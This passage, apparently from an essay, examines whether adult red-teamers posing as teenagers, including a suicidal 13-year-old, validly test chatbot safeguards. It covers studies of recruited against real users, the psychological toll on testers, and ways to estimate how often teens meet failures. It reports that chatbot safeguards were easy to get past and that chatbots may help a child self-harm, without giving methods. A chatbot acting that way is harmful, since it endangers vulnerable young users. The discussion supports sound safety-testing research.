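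Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Pluribus News that getting past the safeguards had been all too easy, although developers sometimes object that testers have to work hard to find failures. If the safeguards are easy to get past, it is more plausible that teenagers will stumble on the same failures. But this doesn't show how often they will, because something easy for an adult who knows what to look for may rarely occur to a child. According to notes by Better Internet for Kids, the Center's representative was asked how companies had responded to its findings and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had described constant work on their safety features.

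### Recruited users against real ones

In 2007, Ai and colleagues tested this kind of substitution in a much less fraught setting. They compared calls that recruited participants made to Let's Go, an automated telephone line for bus information in Pittsburgh, with calls that members of the public made during the line's normal hours.

The recruited callers talked more and spoke faster. The real users asked for help and interrupted the system more often. The researchers found no difference in the overall structure of the conversations.

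Asking when the next bus leaves must be one of the easiest roles to play, yet the recruits still behaved differently, perhaps because people with no bus to catch are more patient with a machine. A team that relied on them would have tested the system too little on interruptions and requests for help, where such a system is likely to struggle. Playing a harder role, such as a suicidal child, probably changes how people talk even more.

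Police officers face a harder version of the task when they take over a child's online account to identify an abuser. The linguists Tim Grant and Nicci MacLeod have studied what this requires. The officer has to match the child's vocabulary, spelling and punctuation, and how the child takes turns and changes the subject. In *Assuming Identities Online* (2016), Grant and MacLeod argue for using experiments to learn how much linguistic description an officer needs to impersonate someone convincingly, since real cases allow little room for trial and error.

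An officer posing as a particular child usually has a record of the child's own messages, which chatbot testers lack. The suspect is also harder to convince than a chatbot, because he has read those messages too. A chatbot may accept a 40-year-old's idea of teenage slang without comment, so testers get no warning when they sound wrong. But, as in an imitation game, convincing one suspect doesn't show that the officer writes as children in general do.

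### The ethical case for substitutes

To test whether a chatbot would help a suicidal 13-year-old harm herself, an adult can pose as the girl and ask. If the purpose is to prove that the failure exists, this works just as well as having a real girl ask, so there isn't even a scientific reason to involve one.

This work can harm the adults who do it, though. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teaming is harder on people than just reviewing disturbing material, because testers take an active part in creating it. A tester may spend days thinking and writing like a white supremacist. In earlier research, red-teamers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and some who were good at the work thought worse of themselves for it.

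Pendse and colleagues base much of their argument on other occupations. Actors who played patients with depression for medical trainees began to notice similar symptoms in their own lives. In a virtual version of Milgram's experiment, participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew the learner was not real. Even a learner who communicated only by text caused some stress.

These parallels make the risk plausible, but they don't show how common it is among red-teamers. Pendse and colleagues collected no new data, and they mention that the testers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their work. Their proposed remedies are easy enough to try anyway. Testers could use separate accounts for the role, vary the kinds of harm they work on, and talk with colleagues afterward about how it felt, as actors do to separate themselves from a character.

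The burden also falls unevenly. Some of the teams Ren and colleagues heard about were made up of interns or junior staff. At one company, managers gradually moved the testing of pornographic output from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. In such cases, using stand-ins shifts harm from vulnerable users to workers who may find it hard to refuse.

The ethical case for stand-ins is weaker when an organization wants to know how often teenagers encounter a failure, because researchers can study past conversations without exposing anyone to anything new. The main risk is then to privacy, and researchers can reduce that risk by getting consent, removing names and restricting access. Teenagers could also read harmless excerpts of the testers' messages and say whether anyone their age would write that way. Asking young adults to remember being 13 is less reliable, since former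 colostomy patients misjudged a condition they had lived with.

A modest sample of real messages would make the existing tests much more useful. Researchers would need only a rough idea of what share of teenagers' messages are direct requests, hints of distress and so on. They could then multiply each share by the failure rate that adult testers had measured for that kind of message, as in the invented example. They would also have to compare the wording, because the result would be wrong if the testers' hints were more obvious than real ones. Developers could supply the sample from their own records, which outside testers can't see.
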